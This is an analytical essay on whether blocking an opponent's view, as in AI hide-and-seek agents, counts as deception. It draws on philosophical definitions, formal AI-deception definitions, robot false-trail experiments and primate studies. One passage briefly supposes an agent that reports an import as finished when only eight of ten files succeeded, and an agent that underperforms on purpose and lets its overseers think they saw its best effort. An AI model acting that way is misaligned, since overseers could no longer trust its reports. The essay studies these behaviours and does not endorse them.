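A hider behind a box has kept the seekers from seeing it, but philosophers usually count an act as deception only if the other party ends up believing something false. Researchers who build deceptive agents often leave the term vague. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, report that 39% of the 18 papers they had reviewed on deceptive algorithms in games gave no formal definition of deception.

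### The traditional definition and two used for AI

James Edwin Mahon sets out the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), which he revised in 2015. To deceive someone is to intentionally cause them "to have a false belief that is known or believed to be false". This contains several conditions:

- *Success*: the victim really does end up with a false belief. A lie that nobody believes is still a lie, but a trick that nobody falls for has not deceived anyone.
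- *Intention*: the deceiver causes the false belief on purpose. Someone who passes on the wrong date for a talk in good faith has misled people without deceiving them, though some philosophers would call this deception too.
- *Knowledge*: the deceiver knows, or at least thinks, that the belief is false.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) gives the same view as the standard one, with false belief and intention as its two key elements.

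Deception does not require words. Mahon borrows Kant's example of someone who packs a bag as though leaving on holiday in order to catch a thief. So although the hiders cannot send messages, they could in principle deceive with boxes, for instance by building an empty shelter as a decoy.

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues gave a formal definition in a 2023 paper, *Honesty Is the Best Policy*. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it and apply it to small games. It refers only to behaviour, so a researcher can check it without settling whether a program has a mind:

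- *Belief*: an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that it is false.
- *Intention*: an agent intends an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another. If the outcome were guaranteed anyway, the agent would not mind switching to the other policy.
- *Deception*: one agent deceives another about a proposition if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the proposition, and the deceiver does not believe it.

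Their example is a war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only the signaller knows which. The signaller defends or retreats, and an opponent sees this and decides whether to attack. The opponent gains by attacking a weak signaller but not a strong one. The signaller gets 2 points if the opponent doesn't attack, and 1 point for the action that suits its type, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak.

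The signaller's best policy is to always defend, and the opponent's best reply is to attack only if the signaller retreats. A weak signaller gets 2 points if it defends, but if it retreats, it is attacked and gets 1 point.

When a weak signaller defends, the opponent holds back. It would have done the same if it had observed that the signaller was strong, and would have attacked if it had observed that the signaller was weak, so it falsely believes that the signaller is strong. The signaller intends the opponent to hold back, because if that were guaranteed, it would switch to the honest policy and collect 3 points whether it was strong or weak. The signaller also knows that it is weak, so it is deceiving the opponent.

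The 2023 survey *AI Deception*, by Park and colleagues, defines deception more loosely, as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of something other than the truth, such as winning a game. This definition does not require the AI to have beliefs or goals. The word "systematic" excludes accidents, much as the requirement of intention does in the traditional definition. A 2025 survey, also called *AI Deception*, does not require intention either. It counts an AI's signals, which can be actions, as deceptive if they lead a receiver to form incorrect beliefs and then act in a way that benefits the AI.

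### The argument

These definitions disagree about intention, but all of them require a false belief. This suggests a short argument about the hiders:

1. Deception requires a false belief, or a functional equivalent in an agent that may not have beliefs in the ordinary sense.
2. A shelter earns the hiders their reward without one.
3. So building a shelter is not, as such, deception.

The second premise rests on the coordinates test: a sound shelter works even against seekers that know exactly where every hider is.

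This argument has a gap, because a strategy that doesn't need a false belief to work can still produce one. A bank vault protects money whether or not robbers know what is inside, but a robber might still wrongly think it is empty.

The definitions mostly resolve this, because they require more than an incidental false belief. The traditional definition requires the deceiver to intend to cause the false belief, and the 2023 survey requires the belief to be a means to some outcome. If a shelter would work just as well against fully informed seekers, their false beliefs are not a means to its success. The words "as such" are still needed, because a team of hiders could build a shelter and also mislead the seekers.

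### Whether a seeker could take an occupied place to be empty

The simulator leaves out whatever is out of a seeker's view but never gives the seeker false information, so any mistake must come from how the network handles the missing information.

Blocking sight could easily create a false belief. Suppose a seeker sees a hider at one end of a wall, and the hider then slips round to the other end. If the seeker heads for the first spot, it is acting as though the hider were still there, and it would presumably have gone elsewhere if it had seen the hider move. By Ward's test, it has a false belief. The same is true of a seeker that passes a wall with a hider behind it and searches the far side of the arena. Mistakes like these were probably common in the first stage, when the hiders only ran.

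By this test, a seeker facing a sound shelter may have no belief, true or false, about whether anyone is inside. To believe that the shelter is empty, the seeker would have to act differently on observing that it is occupied. But if the hiders have locked the ramps and spare boxes, the seeker can't do anything useful with that information, so it might wander around the arena either way. Training doesn't guarantee that a seeker responds only to information it can use, so it might still react, perhaps by staying near the boxes, but this wouldn't harm the hiders.

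The seekers' false beliefs matter more when they have a way into the shelter. If a seeker takes a loose ramp to the wrong place, every step of delay is worth two points to each hider. A decoy shelter might therefore have helped the hiders once the seekers had learned to use ramps, and it would have been a clear case of inducing a false belief. None of the six stages includes a decoy. Building one would have used boxes and preparation time needed for the real shelter, and locking the ramps protected the hiders more reliably.

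Even when a seeker does make a mistake, the hider probably did not intend it in Ward's sense. Suppose a hider ducks behind a wall and the seeker walks off to the far end of the arena. If that walk had been guaranteed in advance, the hider would still have needed the wall, because the seeker could look round and see a hider standing in the open. By contrast, the bluff in the war game becomes pointless once the opponent is certain to hold back.

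The guarantee could be extended to cover where the seeker looks as well as where it walks. The hider would then no longer need the wall, but only because the guarantee would amount to not being seen, which is what the reward measures.

### Whether keeping someone from the truth is enough

In a 1977 paper, the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan challenged the first premise more directly, arguing that deception does not always involve a false belief. They recognised *negative deception*, in which the victim loses a true belief or never acquires it. Mahon gives the example of hiding a section of the newspaper so that someone does not learn about a harmless earthquake in a distant country. That person doesn't believe anything false about the earthquake. If this is deception, hiding behind a box might be too.

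Chisholm and Feehan also held that people can deceive by omission, for example by letting someone remain ignorant of the earthquake. This is separate from whether deception requires a false belief. Hiding the newspaper and dragging a box into a seeker's line of sight are both acts, not omissions. A hider sitting still behind a fixed wall while a seeker walks the wrong way would be closer to deception by omission.

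Mahon doubts that negative deception is deception, because the victim is ignorant, or "in the dark", but not mistaken. Not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from thinking it is Riga. He cites Thomas Carson's 2010 book on lying and deception on this point, and notes that Chisholm and Feehan themselves admit that Augustine and Aquinas did not call hiding the truth deception.

The philosopher Joseph Ellin, whose view appears in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, takes a middle position. He counts deliberately withholding information as deception when the uninformed person is "misled into drawing a false conclusion". *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents that use software tools, has a similar rule for concealment. The agent must have known the fact it withheld, the fact must matter, and the response must leave the user with a false understanding.

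Suppose such an agent has to import ten files, manages eight, and reports only that it has finished. The user will probably conclude that all ten were imported, because people expect a report to mention failures. An agent that deliberately underperformed without saying so might mislead its overseers in the same way, by letting them think they had seen its best effort. A seeker has no comparable reason to expect hiders to reveal themselves, so it need not conclude anything false from not seeing them.

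The middle position seems more plausible than Chisholm and Feehan's, because theirs covers too much. Their broadest definition includes unintentionally preventing someone from acquiring a true belief. By that definition, a person who draws the curtains to keep out the cold deceives passers-by who would otherwise have seen what is in the living room. Requiring intention would exclude this case, but drawing the curtains for privacy would still count as deception.

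Negative deception is also an imperfect fit for shelters, because it requires the shelter to prevent some true belief. This can't simply be a belief about where the hiders are, since a seeker may be able to work that out from a conspicuous cluster of boxes. The shelter may hide details, such as which corner a hider is in, but these have little effect on the score while the walls hold. Ducking behind a wall is a better example, since it usually works only while the seeker doesn't know where to look.

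### Whether a trained network can intend anything

It is too broad to argue that the hiders could not deceive anyone because training by reward produces no intentions. The same argument would rule out deception by a decoy shelter, or by the poker bluffs of the program Pluribus, which the 2023 survey lists as deception.

An appendix to *AI Deception* defends the possibility that AI systems have goals. It draws on functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by the role it plays rather than what it is made of. On one version, desiring something means being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Hiders that fetch a ramp before they close the doors appear to meet this standard. Other functionalists, such as Jerry Fodor, also require internal representations with the right content and causes. Determining whether the hiders have these requires evidence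 about their network, beyond what can be observed in the games.

*A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* distinguishes two ways an agent can come to deceive. In *model-free* deception, it learns by trial and error which behaviour works, without an explicit model of its opponent. In *model-based* deception, it targets the way its opponent makes inferences. The hiders learned by trial and error, so if they did mislead a seeker, "model-free" would be the safer description. Such behaviour could satisfy the 2023 survey's definition, but it is weaker evidence of an intention to make someone believe something than model-based deception would be.

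Ward's behavioural account of intention is less demanding, but it may not fit a single trained hider. Sahbane and colleagues treat an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A hider's network stays fixed after training, so if the boxes became transparent, the hider might keep building useless shelters. Its policy adapted during training, over millions of games. It may therefore make more sense to ascribe the intention to the policy and its training process together than to one hider in one game.

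The argument about shelters holds whether or not the hiders can intend anything. If they can't, they don't deceive on the traditional definition, which requires intention. If they can, they most plausibly intend to be unseen rather than to cause a false belief, since the reward depends on being unseen and the shelter achieves that. Definitions that drop the intention requirement don't change the result, because they still require a false belief to play some role.

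### Robots that leave a false trail

In another game of hide-and-seek, the hider did rely on the seeker forming a false belief. Wagner and Arkin (2011), in *Acting Deceptively*, used small wheeled robots and three hiding places (left, centre and right). The seeker could search only one. A robot driving to a hiding place tended to knock over some of the coloured markers along the way, leaving a trail.

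The hider first drove to each place ten times and recorded which markers stayed standing. It used these records to predict how a seeker would interpret each pattern. If only the red marker was down, for example, there was a 94% chance that the hider was in the centre and a 6% chance that it was on the left. To lay a false trail, the hider drove towards the centre, knocked over the red marker, and then turned towards one of the other places. The seeker had made its own practice trips, and it searched the most likely place according to its own records.

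The seeker went to the wrong place in 15 of 20 trials, or 75%. On its own, this is weak evidence that the trail worked. A seeker choosing at random would be wrong two times in three, and would have about a 30% chance of being wrong in at least 15 of 20 trials. Wagner and Arkin had no control group. They argued that in such a new field, beating a control might only show that the control was weak.

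All five failures occurred in the seven trials in which the hider knocked over the wrong markers or none. In the other 13 trials, the hider laid the trail as planned, and the seeker went to the wrong place every time. Random guessing would produce 13 misses in a row only about once in 200 attempts. This comparison was not planned in advance, but it suggests that the false trail was very effective when the hider laid it correctly. However, the seeker was easy to mislead because it treated every trail as accurate.

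Wagner and Arkin also ran a simulation in which the hider could fake tracks, sounds or heat signatures. The seekers had different combinations of sensors, and the hider could ask up to three questions about them, which the seeker answered honestly. The hider escaped 78% of the time with no questions and 95% with three, because the answers let it choose a fake that the seeker would notice. Seekers with no sensors missed the hider about 66% of the time, roughly the rate for guessing.

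So the seekers that could perceive more were generally worse at finding the hider, because they had more false evidence to act on. This could not happen with an intact shelter. Better sensors might not help a seeker outside one, but they wouldn't mislead it, and a seeker with no sight could never score.

The false trail meets all of Ward's conditions. The seeker calculates a probability for each hiding place and searches the wrong one. The trail would be useless to the hider if the seeker were already certain to go elsewhere or received the hider's coordinates.

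Wagner and Arkin's account of when deception is worthwhile also helps explain why a sheltered hider would not need it. In their account, deception is worthwhile only when the two parties' interests conflict and the deceiver's result depends heavily on what the other party does. Hiders and seekers always have conflicting interests. A hider in the open depends on where the seekers go, but a hider in a sound shelter gets the same score whatever the seekers do.

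Their definition of deception, which comes from biology, is broader than the traditional one and covers any "false communication that tends to benefit the communicator", intentional or not. Even so, they write that a robot whose tracks lead to its real hiding place is not deceiving anyone. A large cluster of boxes with the hiders inside is more like those tracks than a false trail.

### A hider that keeps its route private

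*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which the hider withholds information without faking any. The hider follows one of several routes (six to eight in the simulated version). The robot seeker knows the possible routes but not which one the hider has chosen. It first treats all the routes as equally likely, then updates its estimate whenever it sees the hider.

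At the start, then, the seeker lacks information but has no false belief. In path-planning research, the term for withholding information in this way is *denial*. *Single Real Goal, Magnitude-Based Deceptive Path-Planning* distinguishes denial, which hides key information (for example, by keeping a route private), from deception, which presents misleading information, although it groups both under deceptive tactics.

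The seeker looks for places where the possible routes split, because the hider's next move there reveals the most. It shows itself to the hider so that the hider flees towards one of these places. The seeker then moves out of the hider's view and watches which way the hider goes.

Ghose and colleagues tested this on real robots, with a researcher driving the hider, in five trials for each of six routes. The seeker took an average of 27 time steps to catch the hider. A seeker that explored at random took 39 more steps, and one that only tried to get closer took 24 more.

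In the simulated games, the seeker that tried to get closer kept entering the hider's view and triggering a fixed evasive manoeuvre, which made the seeker's estimate of the hider's route inaccurate. The manoeuvre therefore helped the hider partly by misleading the seeker. The hider did not intend this in any ordinary sense, since it was following a fixed rule for getting out of view. But the seeker was misled regularly, so whether this counts as deception under the 2023 survey's definition depends on whether the seeker's error was a means of escape or only a side effect.

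The more successful seeker comes closer to deception than the hider does. It stays out of view so that the hider will carry on as if nobody were watching. If the hider were certain to continue along its route anyway, the seeker could watch from the open. The hider would take evasive action if it saw the seeker, so by Ward's test it falsely believes that it is unobserved, and the seeker's plan depends on that belief being false. This meets the formal definition, although the researcher driving the real hider knew how the experiment worked and may not have believed anything false.

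Staying out of sight can be deception even without a false trail. The seeker in the 2026 study benefits from what the hider does while it wrongly believes it is alone. OpenAI's hiders, by contrast, earn their reward directly by being out of view, even if every seeker knows where they are.

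## Definitions under which hiding counts as deception

Some fields use the word "deception" more broadly. Scientific American's *Meet the Animal Masters of Illusion* counts among its deceivers animals that go unnoticed by blending into their surroundings or hiding in burrows, a strategy called crypsis. Crypsis works because other animals fail to perceive the hidden one, whereas the prey of a mantis that looks like a dead leaf see the mantis but mistake it for a leaf. If crypsis counts as deception, a hider in a shelter deceives the seekers much as an animal in a burrow deceives a predator.

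Researchers who study primates, military ruses and lying have proposed definitions of deception that seem to cover hiding. Three strategies from the game make good test cases: a secure shelter, a ramp locked at the edge of the arena, and a moving shield, which is a wall that hiders in early versions of the game dragged along between themselves and the seekers.

### Concealment in primates

Whiten and Byrne (1988), in *Tactical deception in primates*, sent a questionnaire to 115 primatologists and sorted the 75 records of apparent deception that came back. Their definition of tactical deception has four parts:

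- The act comes from the animal's normal repertoire.
- The animal uses it rarely, and in a different context from the common, honest version.
- Another individual that knows the animal is "likely to misinterpret what the acts signify".
- The animal benefits.

In one of their examples, a baboon being chased suddenly stood and scanned the horizon, as baboons do when they spot a predator, although there was no predator. The pursuer stopped to look and never resumed the chase.

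Whiten and Byrne sort the records into five classes, and the first is concealment. It includes "hiding from view", in which an animal screens an object, part of its body or its whole body from another's sight. It also includes keeping quiet and avoiding looking at something desirable. One gorilla noticed a half-hidden clump of edible vine, sat down and groomed herself until the others had walked past, then climbed up to get it.

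A shelter fits the description of hiding from view almost perfectly. But Whiten and Byrne also write that an observer can call something concealment only after judging that the other animal "doesn't know where the concealed object is". A seeker that sees a big cluster of boxes can often work out where the hiders are.

The shelter fits the full definition less well. Hiders that have learned to build shelters do so routinely, and there is no honest version of the behaviour that seekers have come to trust. A seeker also doesn't have to misinterpret anything. A moving shield has the same problems, and it also gives away the hider's location at every step. A locked ramp doesn't qualify at all, since it stands in plain view.

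So the category is wider than the definition it is supposed to fall under. Two of the commentaries printed with Whiten and Byrne's paper support the narrower reading. Suzanne Chevalier-Skolnikoff objected that some of the concealment records, such as baboon mothers ignoring infants that beg for milk, were not deceptive because the animals sent no dishonest signals. The biologist Stuart Altmann argued that tactical deception essentially involves a false "metasignal", a signal about how to interpret other behaviour. Hiders stacking boxes send no such signal, unlike an animal that bounds up playfully and then attacks.

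### The baboon behind the rock

An observation by the primatologist Hans Kummer is the hardest case for anyone who wants to keep hiding and deception apart. He was watching a resting group of hamadryas baboons from a cliff. Over 20 minutes, an adult female shifted about two metres, still seated, until she was behind a rock about 50 centimetres high. There she began to groom a subadult male, behaviour that the group's adult male leader often would not tolerate.

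Kummer judged that the leader could see the female's tail, her back and the crown of her head, but not her face, front or arms. The young male was bent over and out of the leader's sight. So the leader could tell that she was there, but probably not what she was doing. Kummer doubted that the arrangement was an accident only because she had approached so slowly, inch by inch.

Whiten and Byrne argue that she was adjusting her posture to what the leader could see, since a simpler rule, such as moving until she could not see him, would not explain it. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett replied that she need not have been thinking about the leader's mind. An animal might understand line of sight physically, as whether something stands in between, and stay out of it as a hunting animal stays downwind of its prey. Hare and colleagues (2006) also consider it unclear whether records of tactical deception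 show intentional deception.

Kummer's record doesn't directly show whether the leader was deceived. Whiten and Byrne suggest comparing how often the other animal reacts when something is concealed and when it is not. If it reacts less often to the concealed version, they count that as evidence of deception. This would show that the concealment worked, but not whether the leader wrongly thought the female was resting or had no idea what she was doing.

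The first possibility is quite likely because part of her stayed in view. From where the leader sat, she presumably looked like a female resting by a rock. If she had disappeared completely, he might have gone to look for her.

This would be a false belief by the behavioural test that Ward and colleagues use. The leader stayed where he was, as he presumably would have if he had seen her sitting idle, and he would probably have stepped in if he had seen the grooming. She would not have needed the rock if he had been certain to do nothing. So if the slow approach was deliberate, the baboon may well count as a deceiver even on a definition that requires a false belief. That makes her a poor example of hiding that is deceptive without one.

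Seekers looking at the shelter don't see anything like the baboon's back and tail, an innocent sight from which they could draw the wrong conclusion. A hider couldn't copy the baboon in this game anyway, because a seeker's observations either include a hider or leave it out, and the whole hiding team loses a point when any hider is in view.

The baboon also needed the leader not to know what was going on behind the rock. The rock was half a metre high and would not have stopped him from coming over, so it would have been useless to her if he had known. Sheltered hiders do not depend on the seekers' ignorance in this way, because a sound shelter still works against seekers that know exactly where everyone is.

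Another record in the collection looks more like the shelter, because a female gelada hid her whole body from the leading male while she mated with a younger one. But she too needed him not to know what she was doing. In both cases, what the male could have done if he had known matters more than how much of the animal was hidden.

### Hiding the real and showing the false

*Cheating and Deception* (Bell and Whaley, 1982) defines deception as "the advantageous distortion of perceived reality". It divides deception into hiding the real and showing the false, with three methods for each. Bell and Whaley wanted a theory that would cover card tricks, camouflage and military ruses.

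| Hiding the real | Showing the false |
|---|---|
| *Masking*: blending in, or becoming invisible | *Mimicking*: copying features of something real |
| *Repackaging*: making a thing look like something else | *Inventing*: creating something that did not exist |
| *Dazzling*: confusing an observer who knows the thing is there | *Decoying*: drawing attention to a false alternative |

In their view, showing something false always involves hiding the truth, because a false picture works only if the true one is hidden, but people almost never need to show anything false when they hide something.

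The scheme is broad, as the answers to the book's quiz show. They classify a silencer on a pistol as masking, and searchlights that an attacking force points at enemy lines at night as dazzling, although a soldier who can't see because of the light may not believe anything false. If dazzling him counts as deception, putting a box in front of a seeker seems to count too. Bell and Whaley also describe a duck hunter as masked by his blind, which is about the closest their examples come to a shelter.

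The closest example to the moving shield is the army in *Macbeth* that advances on the castle carrying branches cut from Birnam Wood. Bell and Whaley class this as masking while the soldiers are unobserved and as dazzling once they start to march, and say that the camouflage mattered less as the army got closer. A wall sliding across an empty plane would presumably be dazzling too, but it would do little to confuse a seeker about where the hider was.

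A locked ramp is not deception on this scheme, because it neither hides anything real nor shows anything false.

However, Bell and Whaley also say that a deception succeeds only if the opponent accepts the planner's false impression as real. A sound shelter works whatever the seekers believe. So, as with the primate records, the hiders' behavior fits the list of methods but not the account of what the methods are for.

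### Denial and deception

Intelligence analysts, like the path-planning researchers, usually distinguish the two halves of this scheme, which they call "denial and deception". Denial means keeping an adversary from getting true information, for example by encrypting messages or parking missiles under a roof. Deception means leading the adversary to a false conclusion.

Bell and Whaley describe how Napoleon muzzled the press and guarded against enemy agents before a campaign. He also planted articles in the newspapers he controlled, and during the campaign he kept renaming units and launching feints. An intelligence analyst would classify the muzzling as denial and the planted articles as deception, but Bell and Whaley include all of these measures in one "plan of deception".

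It makes practical sense to plan denial and deception together, since a planted story about an army's destination will fail if the next day's paper prints the true one. But secrecy is useful even to a general who plants no stories, so the distinction is still worth making. The shelter and the moving shield are denial on its own, because the hiders block the seekers' view and make no further use of the seekers' ignorance. Locking a ramp denies the seekers access to a position, and only indirectly a view.

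### Concealing information

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argued in 2013 for a wider notion of deception. As Krstić (2021) summarises her view, liars need only intend to be deceptive, and being deceptive may consist in concealing information. She was responding to a puzzle about lying. Suppose a student who has cheated denies it to a dean who already knows the truth, and both know that the dean won't believe the denial. The student seems to be lying but isn't trying to make the dean believe anything false. Many philosophers concluded that lying does not require deception, and Lackey widened the notion of deception to avoid that conclusion.

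Schäfer (2024), in *It’s not a lie if you’re not intending to be deceptive*, quotes the two definitions that Lackey gave in a later book:

- *Deceit*: A deceives B about whether p is true just when A "aims to bring about a false belief in B" on that question.
- *Deception*: A is deceptive to B if A "aims to conceal information from B regarding whether p".

Concealing means doing things "to hide information from someone", and Lackey contrasts it with withholding information. Suppose she wants to find a home for a puppy that is not housebroken. She withholds information if she doesn't mention the problem and nobody asks, but she conceals it if she throws out all the training pads before a visitor arrives.

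By this standard, a hider that stays behind the wall where it happened to start is probably only withholding information, while one that drags a box into a seeker's line of sight is acting to hide, though both earn the same reward. Locking a ramp does not conceal anything.

It is less obvious that a shelter conceals *information*. If a seeker already knows that the hiders are behind the boxes, there may be nothing to conceal about whether they are there. But Lackey holds that the student conceals something by refusing to confess, even though the dean already knows that the student cheated. If someone can conceal information from a person who already has it, the hiders can too, whether they are inside a shelter or behind a moving wall.

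This seems more like a weakness in Lackey's account than evidence that shelters are deceptive. The dean has no confession and the seeker has no view of the hiders, but both know the fact in question. Anyone who doubts that the student's denial is deceptive has the same reason to doubt that the shelter is.

Schäfer criticises the line between concealing and withholding on other grounds. Lackey describes a teacher who believes in creationism but tells her class that humans evolved, because the evidence supports it. Lackey says the teacher is not being deceptive, since her own beliefs are irrelevant to the lesson and she would share them if a pupil asked. Schäfer argues that Lackey's own distinction makes the teacher a liar. Whoever is right, Lackey's defence of the teacher doesn't apply to the hiders, because their position is what the seekers are trying to find out.

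Lackey takes her account of concealing from Thomas Carson, who does not draw the same conclusion from it. In *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, Carson defines deception roughly as intentionally causing false beliefs, and treats withholding information as separate from deception.

### Curtains and locked doors

Chisholm and Feehan's negative deception is open to the objection that it makes drawing the curtains for privacy deceptive. The same objection applies here. An opaque door hides a room just as a curtain does, but locking it only keeps people out, which none of these definitions counts as deception.

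In 2004, David Livingstone Smith defined lying even more broadly, as behaviour whose function is "to provide others with false information or to deprive them of true information". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites this among the objections to the traditional definition. Taken literally, Smith's definition is too broad, because it makes a person who draws the curtains for privacy a liar.

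Whiten and Byrne could answer by appealing to their full definition. People draw their curtains every evening, in the ordinary context for doing so, and the neighbours don't misinterpret it. This is a good answer, but it also implies that the shelter isn't deception.

Bell and Whaley could accept that curtains deceive, since they were cataloguing methods and someone planning a ruse needs to know about curtains. But then we could no longer tell from the word "deception" whether anybody was fooled. Alternatively, they could require that the victim accept an illusion, in which case neither the curtains nor the shelter would count as deception.

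Lackey can less easily deny that drawing the curtains is deceptive, because doing so to stop people from finding out what is inside conceals information in her sense. On her account, the person isn't lying, since a lie also requires stating something one believes to be false, but they are still being deceptive. She could restrict her definition of deception to statements, but then it would not apply to the hiders, which cannot send messages.

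None of these replies explains why hiding in a shelter would count as deception but closing the curtains would not. The obvious difference is that the seekers are opponents trained to find the hiders, whereas most passers-by don't care about seeing in. That makes hiding more valuable to the hiders, but it doesn't make the seekers any more mistaken than the passers-by.

### Two different claims

It is easy to slide between saying that blocking sight *is* deception and saying that it *has something in common* with deception.

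Bell and Whaley's list of methods supports the first claim, as do Smith's definition and biologists' use of the word for animals in burrows. Lackey's definition supports it only if a view counts as information even for someone who already knows what it would show. Even then, the hiders would be deceptive but not guilty of deceit. Whiten and Byrne's description of their category of hiding from view supports the claim when read alone, but their full definition does not. The intelligence analysts' distinction and definitions that require a false belief count against it.

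The second claim is that hiders, like many deceivers, gain by controlling what someone else can observe. People can accept this whichever definition of deception they use. Bell and Whaley give the strongest reason to think the connection matters, which is that nobody can show a false picture without hiding the true one. So an agent that has learned to block an opponent's view has learned something a deceiver could use.

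But the second claim is also much weaker. It follows almost directly from the scoring rule, which rewards hiders for being out of view. It even covers the locked ramp indirectly, because a seeker that can't climb can't look over the wall. The baboon's opponent may have been mistaken about something, but hiders in a sound shelter don't need the seekers to be mistaken.

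## What the agents learned about the seekers' view

A hider that drags a box between itself and a seeker may represent what the seeker can see, or it may have learned only that certain arrangements of boxes lead to reward. The difference matters for deception because an agent that can work out what another agent sees has part of what it would need to mislead it, while a habit of arranging boxes is useful only in environments with boxes.

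### The five transfer tests

After training their agents on hide-and-seek, Baker and colleagues gave them five new tasks to do alone, to test whether anything they had learned would carry over. They compared these agents with one that started from an untrained network and one that had practised *count-based exploration*, in which an agent earns reward for reaching situations it has rarely been in. In four of the tasks, the agents trained on the task itself, so the results measure how fast they learned and how well they ended up doing.

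- *Object counting*: The agent can't move. It watches six boxes go left or right at random and disappear behind walls, and much later it has to give the number that went each way. The researchers froze the network and trained only a small classifier to read the answer from its memory. Hide-and-seek agents did slightly worse than exploration agents.
- *Lock and return*: The agent has to find a box in an arena with six random rooms, lock it and go back to where it started. Hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both of the others.
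- *Sequential lock*: Four boxes lie in three rooms that have ramps but no doors. Each box locks only when its turn comes, and the agent has to discover the order by trying. Hide-and-seek agents again did slightly better than both.
- *Construction from a blueprint*: The agent has eight boxes and has to put one on each of up to four marked sites. Hide-and-seek agents did slightly better here too.
- *Shelter construction*: The agent has to enclose a cylinder with boxes. Hide-and-seek agents reached the same final reward as untrained ones but learned slightly more slowly.

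These differences are small, and most of them rest on three training runs per type of agent.

Baker and colleagues also ran the tests on agents saved at each of the six stages. Scores on lock and return rose from stage to stage and ended 20% higher than they began, which suggests that the agents' memory for places improved. But agents from the first stage, which only ran and chased, did much better at object counting than the baselines and all the later agents.

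The researchers don't explain this. One guess is that both teams benefit from tracking things behind walls while the hiders are running around, but less so once the hiders sit in a shelter. If so, the agents may have tracked their opponents' positions best when the hiding was crudest.

### A test of blocking sight

Shelter construction is the closest test of whether the agents had learned to block a view. The cylinder stands at a random spot in an otherwise empty room with three long boxes and five square ones. On every step, 100 rays run towards it from evenly spaced points on the outer walls. If *n* of them hit the cylinder, the agent's reward is −0.001*n*. The agent therefore loses 0.1 points per step, or 15 over a 150-step episode, if the cylinder is exposed on all sides, and loses nothing if it is fully enclosed.

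The hiders had built shelters for hundreds of millions of games, but this gave them no advantage. Agents from the first stage, before any hider had learned to use a box, also did about as well on the two construction tasks as agents from later stages. This is fairly good evidence that the hiders had not learned a general skill of blocking sight that they could easily apply elsewhere.

Baker and colleagues think the skills were "entangled" and hard to fine-tune. In their view, what a network learns about building a shelter is mixed up with everything else it learns in the game, and further training can't easily separate it. They conjecture that hide-and-seek helped where agents could reuse general features, such as a way of encoding where boxes are, but not where they needed to reuse a skill. This is plausible for shelter construction but less convincing for object counting, where the agent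 only watches and the researchers did not fine-tune the network.

The result is much weaker evidence of whether hiders represent the seekers' view. The task has no seekers, and the rays come from every side, so an agent gains nothing by working out where anyone is looking from. The agent also has to protect an object instead of itself. In hide-and-seek, hiders build from the inside and often use a wall as one side of the shelter, but in this task the cylinder is always some distance from the room's walls.

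The scoring may also have limited how much earlier training could help. Each blocked ray improves the score immediately, so an untrained agent gets useful feedback from the first box it happens to push into place. In hide-and-seek, by contrast, hiders in a shelter with one gap can score as badly as hiders with no shelter if a seeker finds the gap.

Commenting on the tests, Igor Mordatch, one of the researchers, told Quanta Magazine that the agents' behaviour seemed humanlike but that it wasn't clear their knowledge was organised in a humanlike way. In the same article, the computer scientist Marc Toussaint asked whether such work aims to fit agents to one niche, as evolution does, or to reproduce the ability of humans and higher animals to deal with unfamiliar situations. Researchers who study what animals understand about seeing rely heavily on such situations.

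### Chimpanzees that hide from a competitor

Hare, Call and Tomasello (2006), in *Chimpanzees deceive a human competitor by hiding*, had eight zoo chimpanzees compete with a person for pieces of banana. The person sat in a transparent booth with one piece on each side, and could pull a piece out of reach when a chimpanzee came for it. Three of the choices they offered are especially relevant:

- The person's face pointed towards one piece and their chest towards the other. On average, the chimpanzees went for the piece the person wasn't facing in 67% of the trials in which they approached.
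- An opaque barrier stood on one side and a transparent one on the other. They chose the opaque side 71% of the time. This was not a significant preference, because some of them disliked the opaque barrier even when nobody was there, but seven of the eight chose it the first time they approached.
- A solid barrier stood on one side. On the other were two half-size barriers with the same total area, which left the approach partly visible. They chose the solid barrier 77% of the time, and again seven of the eight did so on their first approach.

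The first approaches matter because the chimpanzees had not yet had a chance to learn within the test which side would get them food. In all three of these set-ups, the person took the food away whichever piece the chimpanzee went for, yet the preference for hiding persisted.

Some chimpanzees also took detours, moving one to three metres away from the food and then coming back by a route the person couldn't see. They did this in about 15% of trials in the first two tests, but never when the person had left the room or in the third test, where the barriers already hid their departure. Hare and colleagues suggest that the chimpanzees may have been hiding their attempt to hide. They tentatively describe the behaviour as "active concealment", a level of deception between withholding information and falsifying it.

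In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) conceal visual and auditory information from others* (2006), Melis, Call and Tomasello extended this to sound. When chimpanzees could approach unseen but had to reach for the food through a tunnel, they preferred an opaque tunnel to a clear one. When both tunnels were clear and the person was looking away, they preferred a silent tunnel to one that made a loud noise.

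### Povinelli's objection

The psychologist Daniel Povinelli doubts that results like these show any understanding of seeing. A chimpanzee could follow rules about things it can observe, such as "leave food alone if a face is pointing at it". In experiments he and Timothy Eddy published in 1996, chimpanzees begged for food from people who had buckets over their heads. This is hard to explain if the chimpanzees understood that a bucket stops someone from seeing.

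In *Chimpanzee minds* (2003), Povinelli and Vonk suggest that humans and chimpanzees share an old system for representing behaviour, and that humans added a second one that explains the same behaviour in terms of mental states. If so, the two species would behave very similarly, and a person watching a chimpanzee hide would naturally assume it was thinking about what its competitor could see, whether or not it was.

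Hare and colleagues designed their 2006 tests partly to answer Povinelli, but the dispute continued. An experimenter has to give the animal some observable sign of what its competitor can see, such as the direction of the competitor's head or a barrier in the way, so the animal may be responding to the sign and not to what the competitor sees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Social Cognition* (2024) calls this the "logical problem". In 2007, Penn and Povinelli accepted that it is sophisticated to track where a competitor is looking across all the control conditions, but they still called it behaviour-reading.

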